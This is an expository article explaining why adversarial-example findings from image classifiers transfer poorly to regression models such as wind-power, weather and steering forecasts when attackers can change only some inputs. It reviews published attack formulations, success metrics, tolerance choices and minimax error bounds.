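# Why adversarial-example results from image classifiers may not transfer to regression models with constrained attackers

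## What did research on image classifiers show, and what did it assume?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, the alteration is a faint pattern added to a photograph, which people don't notice but which makes the model misidentify the object. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for neural networks since 2013, mostly on image classifiers, and the field's standard attacks, defences and leaderboards come from that work.

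Many models in daily use predict quantities rather than classify images. They forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, or estimate the temperature inside a machine from a handful of sensors, and an attacker could often tamper with only some of their inputs. How much of the image research applies to these models depends on what the researchers assumed. Some of their assumptions are easy to miss because they are so obviously true of photographs.

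### Terms

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a finite list. It computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, write this as

k(x) = argmaxₗ fₗ(x)

where x is the input, fₗ(x) is the score of label l, and k(x) is the label that comes out. The margin is the gap between the top score and the next one, and the label holds for as long as that gap stays above zero. A regression model outputs a number or a set of numbers instead, such as a demand forecast in megawatts or a temperature for each point of a room.

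The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, so the model receives x + δ. Researchers measure the perturbation's size with one of three norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero entries of δ, the ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. For example, a perturbation of (3, 0, −4) has an ℓ0 norm of 2, an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 4. The limit on the attacker is called the budget and is often a single number ε. The feasible set is the set of all perturbations available to a given attacker. Image researchers mostly use the ℓ∞ norm. A budget of 8/255, the usual one for small photographs, lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use.

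In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how changes to the input affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to rely on the model's outputs for trial inputs or on a substitute model.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model mislabels, usually counted only over inputs it classified correctly before the attack. Defenders tend to report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that no perturbation within the budget can make it misclassify. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this gives only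 an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist that nobody has found.

### The attacks and what they found

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They posed the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to k(x + δ) = l, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1

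The last condition ensures that x + δ is still a valid image. If any wrong label will do, the first condition becomes k(x + δ) ≠ k(x). Every network and image tested yielded an altered image that met the conditions and was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one demonstration, altered versions of unrelated photographs were all classified as "ostrich".

Random noise was much less effective than tailored perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits barely readable, but it was never right under tailored perturbations about a sixteenth as large. Tailored perturbations also transferred between networks, which makes many black-box attacks possible. Those that Szegedy and colleagues computed against one small network made another network, with layers of a different size, misread 20.3% of the digits,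 while somewhat stronger random noise caused that second network no errors.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Their argument starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the shifts push the output the same way. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the output moves by εmn. Random noise does little because its effects mostly cancel. For a fixed ε, the attack's effect grows with the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and an illustrative average absolute weight of 0.01, the output moves by about 10.5.

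Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and they turned it into the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and y is the correct label. The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL to determine whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises it. This requires only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a large photograph, ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the predicted label.

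One alternative to the linear account comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who measured the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a single class. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas the real photographs of a class fill only 10 to 20. Almost any image therefore lies close to the region of almost any class. Both explanations could be right, and both attribute the vulnerability to the large number of inputs an attacker can change, which matters when attackers are constrained.

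The other standard attack problem fixes the radius and asks whether any flip exists inside it:

find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that k(x + δ) ≠ y

A label jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient for the attacker to follow. The usual way round this is to maximise the loss over the feasible set and then check whether the label has changed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this maximisation the centre of both attack and defence, and solved it with projected gradient descent:

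xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Each round takes a small fast-gradient step of size α from the current image xₜ. The operation Π then moves the result to the nearest point the budget allows. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel's change to the allowed range. The attacker repeats this from several random starting points and keeps the image with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also trained networks against the attack, a defence now called adversarial training. These networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack, and more than 95% and 64% under the weaker transfer attacks.

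The two problems fail in different ways, as Balda and colleagues observe. The smallest flip may be large enough to see, and the best perturbation within a radius may not flip anything. They also give a rule of thumb that connects the two. To a first approximation, the smallest perturbation that flips a label has size

margin ÷ ‖gradient of the margin‖

where, for an ℓ∞ budget, the bottom of the fraction is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An image is safe when its label wins by a lot, or when the winning gap responds only weakly to the pixels.

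Defences have improved since, but the problem remains unsolved. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top model on the public leaderboard RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.04% for the model from Mądry and colleagues and zero for a network with ordinary training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, the most robust model catalogued in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 78.80% of images correctly when they are clean and 62.12% under attack at 4/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and reports that the gains from more data level off logarithmically.

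### The assumptions

Each of these results leans on features that photographs and their labels have, and that forecasts and sensor readings mostly lack.

An image classifier chooses its output from a finite list of labels. The list gives the attacker a target, and it also affects robustness scores. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. At the same perturbation budget, the leading model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table keeps only 42.66% accuracy. Part of the drop from CIFAR-10 comes from the harder task, since that model gets 75.22% right with no attacker present. But the attacks also flip 43% of the images it gets right, compared with 21% for the leading CIFAR-10 model. Robust accuracy therefore depends partly on the labels and the data. A demand forecast has no list of labels and, as Balda and colleagues note of regression in general, no natural margin. Almost any perturbation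 therefore changes the forecast a little, but there is no class boundary for it to cross.

Image researchers also assume that a small change leaves the correct label the same. Szegedy and colleagues state this outright, and Goodfellow and colleagues limit their argument to problems with "well-separated classes", where a change too small for the sensor to record should never matter. Balda and colleagues make the assumption explicit with an "oracle classifier", a stand-in for the human eye whose label the attack must not change. The assumption is surely fine for a photograph of a dog, and it means researchers don't have to work out the correct label for the altered image. But if an attacker raises the temperature reading used in a demand forecast by two degrees, the correct forecast for the altered input may also be higher, because people run more air conditioning on hotter days.

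The fast gradient sign method also assumes that the attacker can change every pixel. The sum εmn is large only because n is large. In the linear example above, an attacker who could change only ten of the 150,528 values would move the output by 0.0007 instead of 10.5. Similarly, someone who has tampered with three of two hundred sensors controls only three entries of δ, and the rest must be zero.

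The perturbation budget in the image work stands in for human perception. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and they left better notions of similarity to future research. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which would be a huge change to most photographs. They defended it by arguing that each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits.

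Even for images, the norm is a rough proxy for human perception, and robustness within it does not make a model categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images, each of which two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the human choices about half the time on the images built around its own disagreements. Exactly one of the two classifiers had to match on every trial, so the average was bound to be 50%, and the result shows only that none of the four stood out. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no role in generating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the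 time. With a monitoring model, the attacker may not need to fool a person at all, and is limited instead by whatever alarms, plausibility checks and physical constraints apply to the readings.

Finally, success is a yes-or-no event. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, write the risk that a classifier f runs against an attacker with radius r as

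E[ max over x′ within r of x of 1{f(x′) ≠ Y} ]

where Y is the true label, E is the average over inputs and labels, and 1{…} equals one if the statement in braces is true and zero if it is false. A photograph of a dog counts the same whether the model calls it a wolf or a container ship. A forecast that is 1% too low and one that is 40% too low are both wrong, but only the second is likely to leave a grid operator short of power.

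This difference affects how to build the model. Zhang and colleagues study classifiers that fit a simple curve within each small neighbourhood of the input space, and they work out how wide the neighbourhoods should be when the attack is a bigger problem than a shortage of data. For a classifier, the width should scale as r^(1/(β+1)), where β measures how smoothly the probability of a label varies with the input. In the corresponding analysis of regression, which two of them published in 2025, the width scales as r. Ignoring constants, β = 1 and r = 0.01 give a width of 0.1 for the classifier and 0.01 for the regression model. The classifier needs far more smoothing because its decision boundary has to stay away from its inputs.

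## What counts as a successful attack when there is no label to flip?

Attacking a classifier is a feasibility problem. Either some perturbation in the feasible set changes the label or none does, and an attacker who has found one that works gains nothing from a bigger change. With a regression model, that question is hardly worth asking, because almost any perturbation moves the output a little and nearly every attack would count as a success. What matters is how far the output moves, which makes the attacker's problem one of maximisation:

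maximise D(f(x + δ)) over every δ in S

Here f is the regression model, S is the feasible set and D is the damage the attacker wants to cause. The simplest choice for D is the distance the output moves. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) makes this choice, defining an adversarial example as the point within distance ε of x where the model's output deviates most.

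Suppose a linear model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and the attacker can change every input by up to 0.05. Because all the weights are positive, the attacker raises the output most by raising every input by 0.05. The weights add up to 10, so the output rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is the largest change any allowed perturbation can produce.

Suppose a classifier uses this output as its score and changes its label when the score crosses zero. An attack that shifts the score by 0.5 towards zero flips the label if the score starts 0.4 away, but not if it starts 0.6 away. If the output is a forecast, the attack shifts it by 0.5 in both cases. Halving the budget to 0.025 reduces the shift to 0.25, which is too small to flip either label but still changes the forecast. A defence that halves a model's response to an attack could therefore prevent every label flip in a classifier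 and still leave a forecast with half the original shift.

The attack algorithms hardly need to change. Projected gradient descent already maximises a loss, so someone attacking a regression model can choose a suitable loss and skip the final check on the label. Deciding which loss to use and how to score the result is harder.

### Three goals for an attacker

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, sort attacks on regression models by what the attacker wants the output to do. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants it to be as wrong as possible:

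maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ in S

where y is the correct value and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. In a semi-targeted attack, the attacker also wants a large error, but only if the output satisfies certain conditions, such as staying between a lower bound a and an upper bound b:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ in S, subject to a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b

In a targeted attack, the attacker has a particular output y* in mind and tries to get as close to it as possible:

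minimise L(f(x + δ), y*) over δ in S

Suppose the linear model above correctly forecasts 3.0. An untargeted attacker pushes the forecast to 2.5 or 3.5. A semi-targeted attacker with bounds of 3.1 and 3.3 pushes it to 3.3. A targeted attacker who wants 3.2 reaches it without using the full budget, but one who wants 4.0 can only reach 3.5.

An attacker might settle for less than the largest possible error mainly because people notice absurd forecasts. Heinrich and colleagues point out that an untargeted attacker can't control the size of the error and so risks producing a forecast that is obviously wrong. They attacked a neural network that predicts Germany's wind power from maps of forecast wind speeds, and allowed the attacker to change each wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second. The untargeted attack raised the network's root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight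 to large misses, from 5.24% of installed capacity to 46.18%. Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of installed wind power in 2021, so an error of that size would be about 30 gigawatts. A grid operator would very likely question such a forecast before acting on it.

*Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that predict how much a 5G radio signal weakens on its way to the receiver. The models' error rises sharply above a certain perturbation size, and the paper treats perturbations that large as unsuitable for an attacker because anyone checking the data would take the result for an outlier.

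A targeted attacker can also choose a profitable error. An electricity trader, for example, might profit from a forecast of rising wind power but not from one that is wrong in a random direction. Heinrich and colleagues tried to steer forecasts towards four patterns over eight hours: rising, falling, constant and zigzag. The German network's forecasts followed all four closely. Forecasts from a second type of model, which predicts the output of a single wind farm from a short series of wind speeds, barely moved towards any of them, and even the untargeted attack raised that model's error only from 12.90% of capacity to 15.30%. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. Each German weather map holds 8,500 wind speeds, so the attacker can combine many small changes, as with photographs.

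The untargeted maximum is still worth computing. If the attacker has found the true maximum, no other attack with the same feasible set can cause a larger error by the same measure.

### Choosing a tolerance

Many researchers turn the problem back into a yes-or-no question by choosing a tolerance, the error above which the prediction counts as failed. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, did this for models that choose a car's steering angle from a camera image. They trained a second network to add realistic fog to the image, and defined a successful attack by the condition

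‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖ ≥ θ

where N is the steering model, φ(x) is the foggy image and θ is the smallest deviation that counts. In the linear example, a tolerance of 0.4 means that the attack succeeds and a tolerance of 0.6 means that it fails, just as with the two margins. But a classifier's margin comes from the model and the input, whereas a person has to choose the tolerance, and the success rate depends heavily on the choice.

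Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, attacked models that estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from brain signals. They looked for the smallest perturbation that would raise the output by at least t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to g(x′) − y ≥ t

where g is the model and x′ is the altered input. With t = 0.2, both of their attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time, while random noise of similar size never did. This sounds devastating, but the models' typical error before any attack was between 0.13 and 0.24, so a "success" moved the output by roughly as much as the model was usually wrong anyway. When the researchers tested the models on people who were not in the training data, the more precise of the two attacks raised the typical error by 30 to 49%. That is a real loss of accuracy, though much less dramatic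 than the success rate suggests. (The attack aims for 0.2 and no more, so a larger t might have done more harm.)

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) also attacked steering models in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They measured steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1 and set the tolerance at 0.3, about three times the models' typical error. Four of their five attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the attacker knew the whole model, and the fifth succeeded 36% of the time. The 98% is a stronger result than the near-100% for the brain-signal models because the tolerance was larger relative to the models' typical error. Deng and colleagues chose 0.3 partly because steering errors of that size add up to a significant displacement of the car, and they say users should adjust the number to their own needs.

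They also left out the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known attack on classifiers, saying that it relies on features such as decision boundaries and cannot work on regression models. But one of the two attacks that Meng and colleagues had used the year before was adapted from it, with the tolerance serving as the boundary that a regression model lacks.

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest data on tolerance in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. They attacked four models that reconstruct the flow inside a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at each tolerance when the attacker could change just one input.

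| Model | 10% tolerance | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 100% | 55.8% | 9.4% | 0% |
| NOMAD | 87.0% | 54.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| S-DeepONet | 100% | 51.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 100% | 71.3% | 24.5% | 0% |

The four models look extremely vulnerable at a tolerance of 10% and immune at 40%. The tolerance also changes their ranking. S-DeepONet has the lowest attack success rate at 20% and the second highest at 30%, so which model seems safest depends on a threshold that isn't a property of the models.

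The success rate of an attack on an image classifier depends on the perturbation budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises success rates at a single budget as pointwise measures, and recommends curves that show how accuracy falls as the budget grows. For a regression model, the success rate also depends on the error tolerance. It would probably be best to publish the full distribution of errors at each budget, so that readers can calculate the success rate for their own tolerance.

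### Averages, ratios and scores

The other common approach is to report the error itself, without setting a tolerance. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the researcher still has to summarise many errors in a few numbers.

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) attacked similar classification and regression networks on the same steering images. The classifiers chose between left, straight and right, and the attack on the smaller of the two succeeded every time once the ℓ2 size of the perturbation reached 0.82. The attack on the regression version had no such endpoint. It multiplied the squared error by 2.43 for the median image, by more than 20 for the worst tenth of images, and by 69 for the worst one. An average would hide these large increases, which surely matter most for a car.

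Ratios can also mislead in the other direction. A squared error can grow 69-fold because it started close to zero. Chernikova and colleagues reported that the largest squared error on any image was 0.002 before the attack and 0.014 after it. They had divided the steering angles by 25, so these figures correspond to errors of about 1.1 and 3 degrees. Whether 3 degrees is dangerous depends on the road and the speed, which the 69-fold ratio doesn't take into account.

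Heinrich and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure, the Total Adversarial Robustness Score, for targeted and semi-targeted attacks. It runs from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust) and has two parts. The performance score measures how much accuracy the model loses:

P = min(exp(1 − E(attacked, correct) ÷ E(original, correct)), 1)

E is the root mean square error between two forecasts, "original" is the forecast without an attack, and "attacked" is the forecast under attack. If the attack leaves the error unchanged, P is 1. If the error doubles, P is about 0.37. The deformation score measures how far the attacker has dragged the forecast towards the target:

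Q = min(exp(1 − E(original, target) ÷ E(attacked, target)), 1)

If the forecast gets no closer to the target, Q is 1, and if it lands on the target, Q is practically 0. For a semi-targeted attack, the distance to the target becomes the distance by which the forecast falls outside the bounds. The total score combines the two:

T = (1 + β²)PQ ÷ (β²P + Q)

With β = 1, the score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, so it is low whenever either part is low. A larger β gives more weight to deformation. The score includes both parts because an attacker can miss the target and still ruin the forecast. The German network scored 0.10 or less against every target and set of bounds, though adversarial training raised its scores considerably. The wind-farm models scored at least 0.78.

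The score is useful for comparing attacks on a single model, but it penalises accurate models because it measures accuracy relative to the model's own starting error. If an attack adds 2.4 percentage points to an error of 12.90%, P is about 0.83. If it adds the same 2.4 points to an error of 5.24%, P is about 0.63, even though the second forecast is still much better. The score also barely distinguishes a bad attack from a catastrophic one, because the exponential brings P close to zero for any large increase in error. A fivefold increase gives a P of 0.02 and a tenfold increase gives 0.0001. And since E ignores direction, predicting too much wind counts the same as predicting too little, although only the first is likely to leave the grid short of power.

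Combining Q and P into a total score can also hide what an attack did. When the attacker aimed for a zigzag forecast, the German network had a Q of 0.00 and a P of 0.22, the highest P for any of the four targets. The attacker had almost complete control over the forecast's shape but did comparatively little harm to its accuracy. When the attacker instead tried to keep the forecast between 0 and 25% of capacity, Q was 0.59 and P was 0.12. Part of that high Q may be an artefact, because a forecast that already lies within the bounds automatically gets a Q of 1. The total scores for the two attacks were 0.00 and 0.10, which look much the same. Even an attacker who wants to shift a forecast by only 1%, and does so exactly, brings the total score almost to zero. Heinrich and colleagues publish Q and P alongside the total, and anyone using the score should do the same.

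### Changing a forecast in one place

Many regression models produce thousands of numbers at once, such as a temperature for every point on a map, which makes the choice of measure matter even more. Suppose an attack changes one point out of 1,000 by 10 degrees and leaves the others alone. The largest error is 10 degrees, the root mean square error is about 0.3 degrees and the mean error is 0.01 degrees. A user who watches only the mean would miss the attack, even though the forecast for that point would be badly wrong.

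*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on weather forecasts. The attacker wants to change the forecast for one place, such as a city, by a chosen amount and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Success is therefore measured by how far the new forecast is from the attacker's target at the chosen place, and how far it is from the original forecast elsewhere. The altered input also has to stay close to the real one and keep its natural patterns in space and time, so the method separates the weather data into broad patterns and fine detail, and penalises changes to the fine detail less heavily than changes to the broad patterns.

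The researchers tested FABLE on two neural networks, one that forecasts North American weather and FourCastNet, which forecasts global weather. In the temperature tests, the attacker tried to move the forecast by 9 to 10 degrees. The table compares FABLE with ALA, an earlier attack on renewable-energy forecasts, and with the attack from Heinrich and colleagues, both adapted to the new task. All figures are in standardised units, and lower is better for the attacker.

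| Forecast | Attack | Error at the target | Error elsewhere | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American temperature | FABLE | 0.37 | 1.31 | 0.014 |
| | ALA | 0.36 | 2.40 | 0.015 |
| | Heinrich and colleagues | 0.41 | 9.75 | 0.035 |
| Global temperature | FABLE | 3.05 | 21.6 | 0.009 |
| | ALA | 0.63 | 14.5 | 0.021 |
| | Heinrich and colleagues | 0.69 | 36.6 | 0.021 |
| North American rainfall | FABLE | 69.4 | 60.9 | 0.045 |
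| | ALA | 63.0 | 146.8 | 0.126 |
| | Heinrich and colleagues | 63.0 | 144.0 | 0.267 |

On North American temperature, FABLE works as intended, hitting the target about as well as its rivals while disturbing the rest of the map much less. Deng and colleagues write that it consistently causes smaller errors outside the target, but their figures for global temperature contradict this. ALA had smaller errors there both at the target and elsewhere, although FABLE changed the input less than half as much. On rainfall, FABLE left the rest of the map fairly undisturbed but mostly missed the target, with an error there of 69.4, compared with 69.0 for the best of several batches of random noise.

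Deng and colleagues rank FABLE first overall because it came top in 11 of 20 comparisons. Eight of those 11 comparisons measured how natural the altered input looked, and none measured accuracy at the target. An attacker who cared mainly about the false forecast would often choose ALA.

In the experiments, the attacker also had to trade accuracy at the target against stealth. With the older attacks, a larger budget brought the forecast closer to the target, but it also caused larger errors elsewhere and made the altered input easier to distinguish from the original. With FABLE, the attacker could gain stealth with little loss of accuracy, up to a point. On North American temperature, a moderate penalty on changes reduced their size by a factor of 12 and made the error at the target only 21% worse. A penalty a hundred times stronger made the error at the target more than four times larger,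 with little further gain in stealth.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, restricted the input instead. Their attack, WAAPO, can change only chosen variables or a chosen region, and it penalises abrupt jumps and extreme values. They also attacked FourCastNet, trying to make its 24-hour forecast resemble conditions 120 hours ahead. When the attacker could change only the temperature near the ground, the temperature forecast moved towards the target almost as it did in an unrestricted attack. When the attacker could change only a patch over South America, the forecast changed only within that region, but the temperatures there didn't match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information between neighbouring places, which would dilute a local change. They show these results as maps and give no figure for how close the forecasts came to the target,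 so it's hard to compare WAAPO with FABLE.

They do give the size of the perturbations, relative to random noise that FourCastNet is known to tolerate. The temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times as large as the noise, and the South American one was 0.105 times as large. These ratios make the attack look gentler than it is, because the noise changes all 20 weather variables across the globe, while the attack leaves most of those values alone. Temperature is one variable in 20, so if we count only the values that the attacker could change, the temperature-only perturbation was about two and a half times as large as the noise. The same calculation for the South American patch, which covers about 6% of the map, gives a perturbation about twice as large as the noise. How easy such a perturbation is to spot depends on whether the person checking looks at the whole globe or only at South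 America.

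## How much of a changed output is the model's fault?

Unlike the correct label for a photograph, the correct forecast can change when the inputs change slightly. So when an attack shifts a regression model's prediction, some of the shift may be correct. To work out how much of it is the model's error, researchers have to choose a reference answer to compare the attacked prediction with.

### Three reference answers

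As before, f is the regression model and the attacker changes its input from x to x + δ. Let g be the true function, which gives the correct answer for every input. Researchers can then measure the damage in three ways:

error against the original truth = |f(x + δ) − g(x)|

error against the altered truth = |f(x + δ) − g(x + δ)|

shift from the clean prediction = |f(x + δ) − f(x)|

The original truth is the correct answer for the input before the attack, and the altered truth is the correct answer for the input after it. The clean prediction is the model's prediction without an attack.

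Suppose a town needs 500 megawatts of electricity at 30 °C and another 20 megawatts for each extra degree. An attacker raises the temperature reading from 30 to 32 °C. The table shows how this affects a perfect model, an oversensitive model that predicts 510 megawatts at 30 °C and adds 25 for each extra degree, and a model that always predicts 510.

| Model | Prediction at 30 °C | Prediction at 32 °C | Error against original truth (500) | Error against altered truth (540) | Shift from clean prediction |
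|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 | 540 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Oversensitive | 510 | 560 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Ignores temperature | 510 | 510 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The perfect model scores best only when outputs are compared with the correct value for the altered input. On the other two measures, the model that ignores temperature scores best, although its prediction would be 150 megawatts too low on a 38 °C day.

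The error against the original truth splits into two parts:

f(x + δ) − g(x) = [f(x + δ) − g(x + δ)] + [g(x + δ) − g(x)]

For the oversensitive model, this is 60 = 20 + 40. The 20 is the model's error at the altered input, and half of it was there before the attack. The 40 is the difference between the correct answers at the two temperatures. It doesn't depend on the model, and the output of any model that has learned the true function will also change by 40.

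The right reference for judging a model's output depends on whether the attacker has changed the world or only the data. If someone falsifies a temperature reading, the town is still at 30 °C and still needs 500 megawatts, so the model should be judged against the original demand. If someone heats the water flowing into a machine, the machine will run hotter, and a model that forecasts its temperature should be judged against the new temperature. An attacker who holds a hairdryer to the town's thermometer warms the sensor but doesn't change the town's demand, so the original demand is still the right reference. The distinction doesn't matter for photographs, nor for the foggy driving images that Machiraju and Balasubramanian used, where the fog doesn't change the position of the road.

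The shift from the clean prediction is the easiest to compute because it doesn't require the truth, but on its own it rewards models for ignoring their inputs. The remedy is to count ordinary accuracy as well. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prove that this is nearly as good as knowing the original truth. Let T be the average squared error of the clean predictions plus the average of the largest squared shift an attacker can cause, and let R be the average of the largest squared error against the original truth. Then

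T ÷ 5 ≤ R ≤ 2T

For the oversensitive model at 30 °C, T is 10² + 50² = 2,600 and R is 60² = 3,600, so R is between the limits of 520 and 5,200. These limits are wide, but they rule out a model with a small T and a very large R.

The choice of reference also changes what the attacker needs to know. Lowering the reading to 28 °C or raising it to 32 °C shifts the oversensitive model's output by 50 megawatts. But the output was already too high, so raising the reading gives an error of 60 megawatts against the original truth, while lowering it gives an error of only 40. Peng and Yang point out that the attacker needs to know both the model and the true function, or at least have a good estimate of that function, to find the worst attack. An attacker who knows only the model can maximise the shift and hope that the direction is right.

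Heinrich and colleagues attacked a forecast of Germany's wind power by changing each wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second. The resulting error, measured against the true output for the original wind speeds, was 46% of installed capacity. A turbine's output grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches its maximum at around 12 metres per second. If the wind everywhere really rose from 8 to 8.5 metres per second, output would therefore rise by about 6 percentage points of capacity. By this rough calculation, most of the 46% was surely the model's fault.

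### The problem with demanding zero change

Many defences for classifiers try to keep the output from changing at all within the attacker's budget. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, argue that this goal makes no sense for regression, where the output has to change when the input does. They apply this argument to provable defences, which rely on a classifier's prediction staying exactly the same under small perturbations, and to gradient penalties, which penalise a model during training for responding to its inputs. If the penalty makes the model less responsive than the true function, it underfits.

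Ideally, they suggest, training would leave a model alone whenever

|f(x) − f(x + δ)| ≤ |g(x) − g(x + δ)|

In the town example, this rule would penalise the oversensitive model, whose prediction changes by 50 when the true value changes by 40. It would not penalise the model that ignores temperature, but the ordinary training loss would, because that model's predictions are poor.

Nobody knows g, so Nguyen and Raff estimate the right-hand side from the training data. For each example, they find its nearest neighbour and treat the difference between the two recorded outcomes as the allowed change. If the most similar day to a 500-megawatt day used 522 megawatts, the model's prediction can change by 22 megawatts in that neighbourhood without a penalty. The estimate is crude because two neighbouring days can differ through noise, which makes the allowance too generous, or match by chance, which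 makes it zero. It still worked fairly well as a defence, beating two alternatives under the stronger attack on five of six data sets.

In their tests, Nguyen and Raff measured the error against the original outcome. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes the perturbation does not change the true response, which is "not absolutely true". For falsified data, the original outcome is the right reference. But if the inputs had really changed, their error figures would include some change in output that even a perfect model would show.

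### The best error anyone could achieve

The perfect model in the table had an error of 40 megawatts against the original truth. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, address whether another model could have had a smaller error, and their answer covers any true function and any set of perturbations.

Suppose the reading is 32 °C and the attacker can move it by up to 2 degrees either way. The real temperature could be anything from 30 to 34 °C, so the real demand could be anything from 500 to 580 megawatts. The safest prediction is the midpoint, 540, which is wrong by at most 40. In general, even someone who knows the true function exactly can't guarantee an error smaller than

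½ × [largest g(x) − smallest g(x)]

where x ranges over every original input that the attacker could have turned into the one received. The overall guarantee is set by the input where this range is widest.

The midpoint of the possible demands isn't always the true demand at the reported temperature. Towns use more electricity in both hot and cold weather, so suppose demand is 400 megawatts at 18 °C and rises by 20 for each degree in either direction. If an attacker can shift the reading by up to 2 °C, a reading of 18 °C means the real temperature is between 16 and 20 °C and the real demand is between 400 and 440. A model that predicts 400 could be wrong by 40, whereas one that predicts 420 could be wrong by only 20. But the second model is 20 megawatts too high whenever the 18 °C reading is accurate.

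Real models have to learn the true function from data, which adds a second error. Peng and Yang show that the two errors add up, to within a factor of two. They fit an ordinary model and then, for each input, predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that this model gives within the attacker's reach. If the ordinary model's largest expected error is 10 megawatts and the unavoidable error is 40, the new model's largest expected error under attack is at most 50, and no method can guarantee less than 40.

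To say how these errors depend on the amount of data, statisticians use the minimax risk, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest function in some class. Here the class is defined by a smoothness β. If β = 1, the function can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. A β below 1 allows sharper changes, like that of the square root near zero, and a β above 1 requires smooth slopes as well. With n data points, d inputs that each run from 0 to 1, and an attacker who can move the input by a distance r, the smallest achievable average error is of the order

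n^(−β/(2β+d)) + r^min(1, β)

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is the error added by the attack. (For the largest error instead of the average, n becomes n/log n.) Peng and Yang call the radius at which the two terms are equal the critical value. The attack changes the order of the error only above this radius, where the second term dominates.

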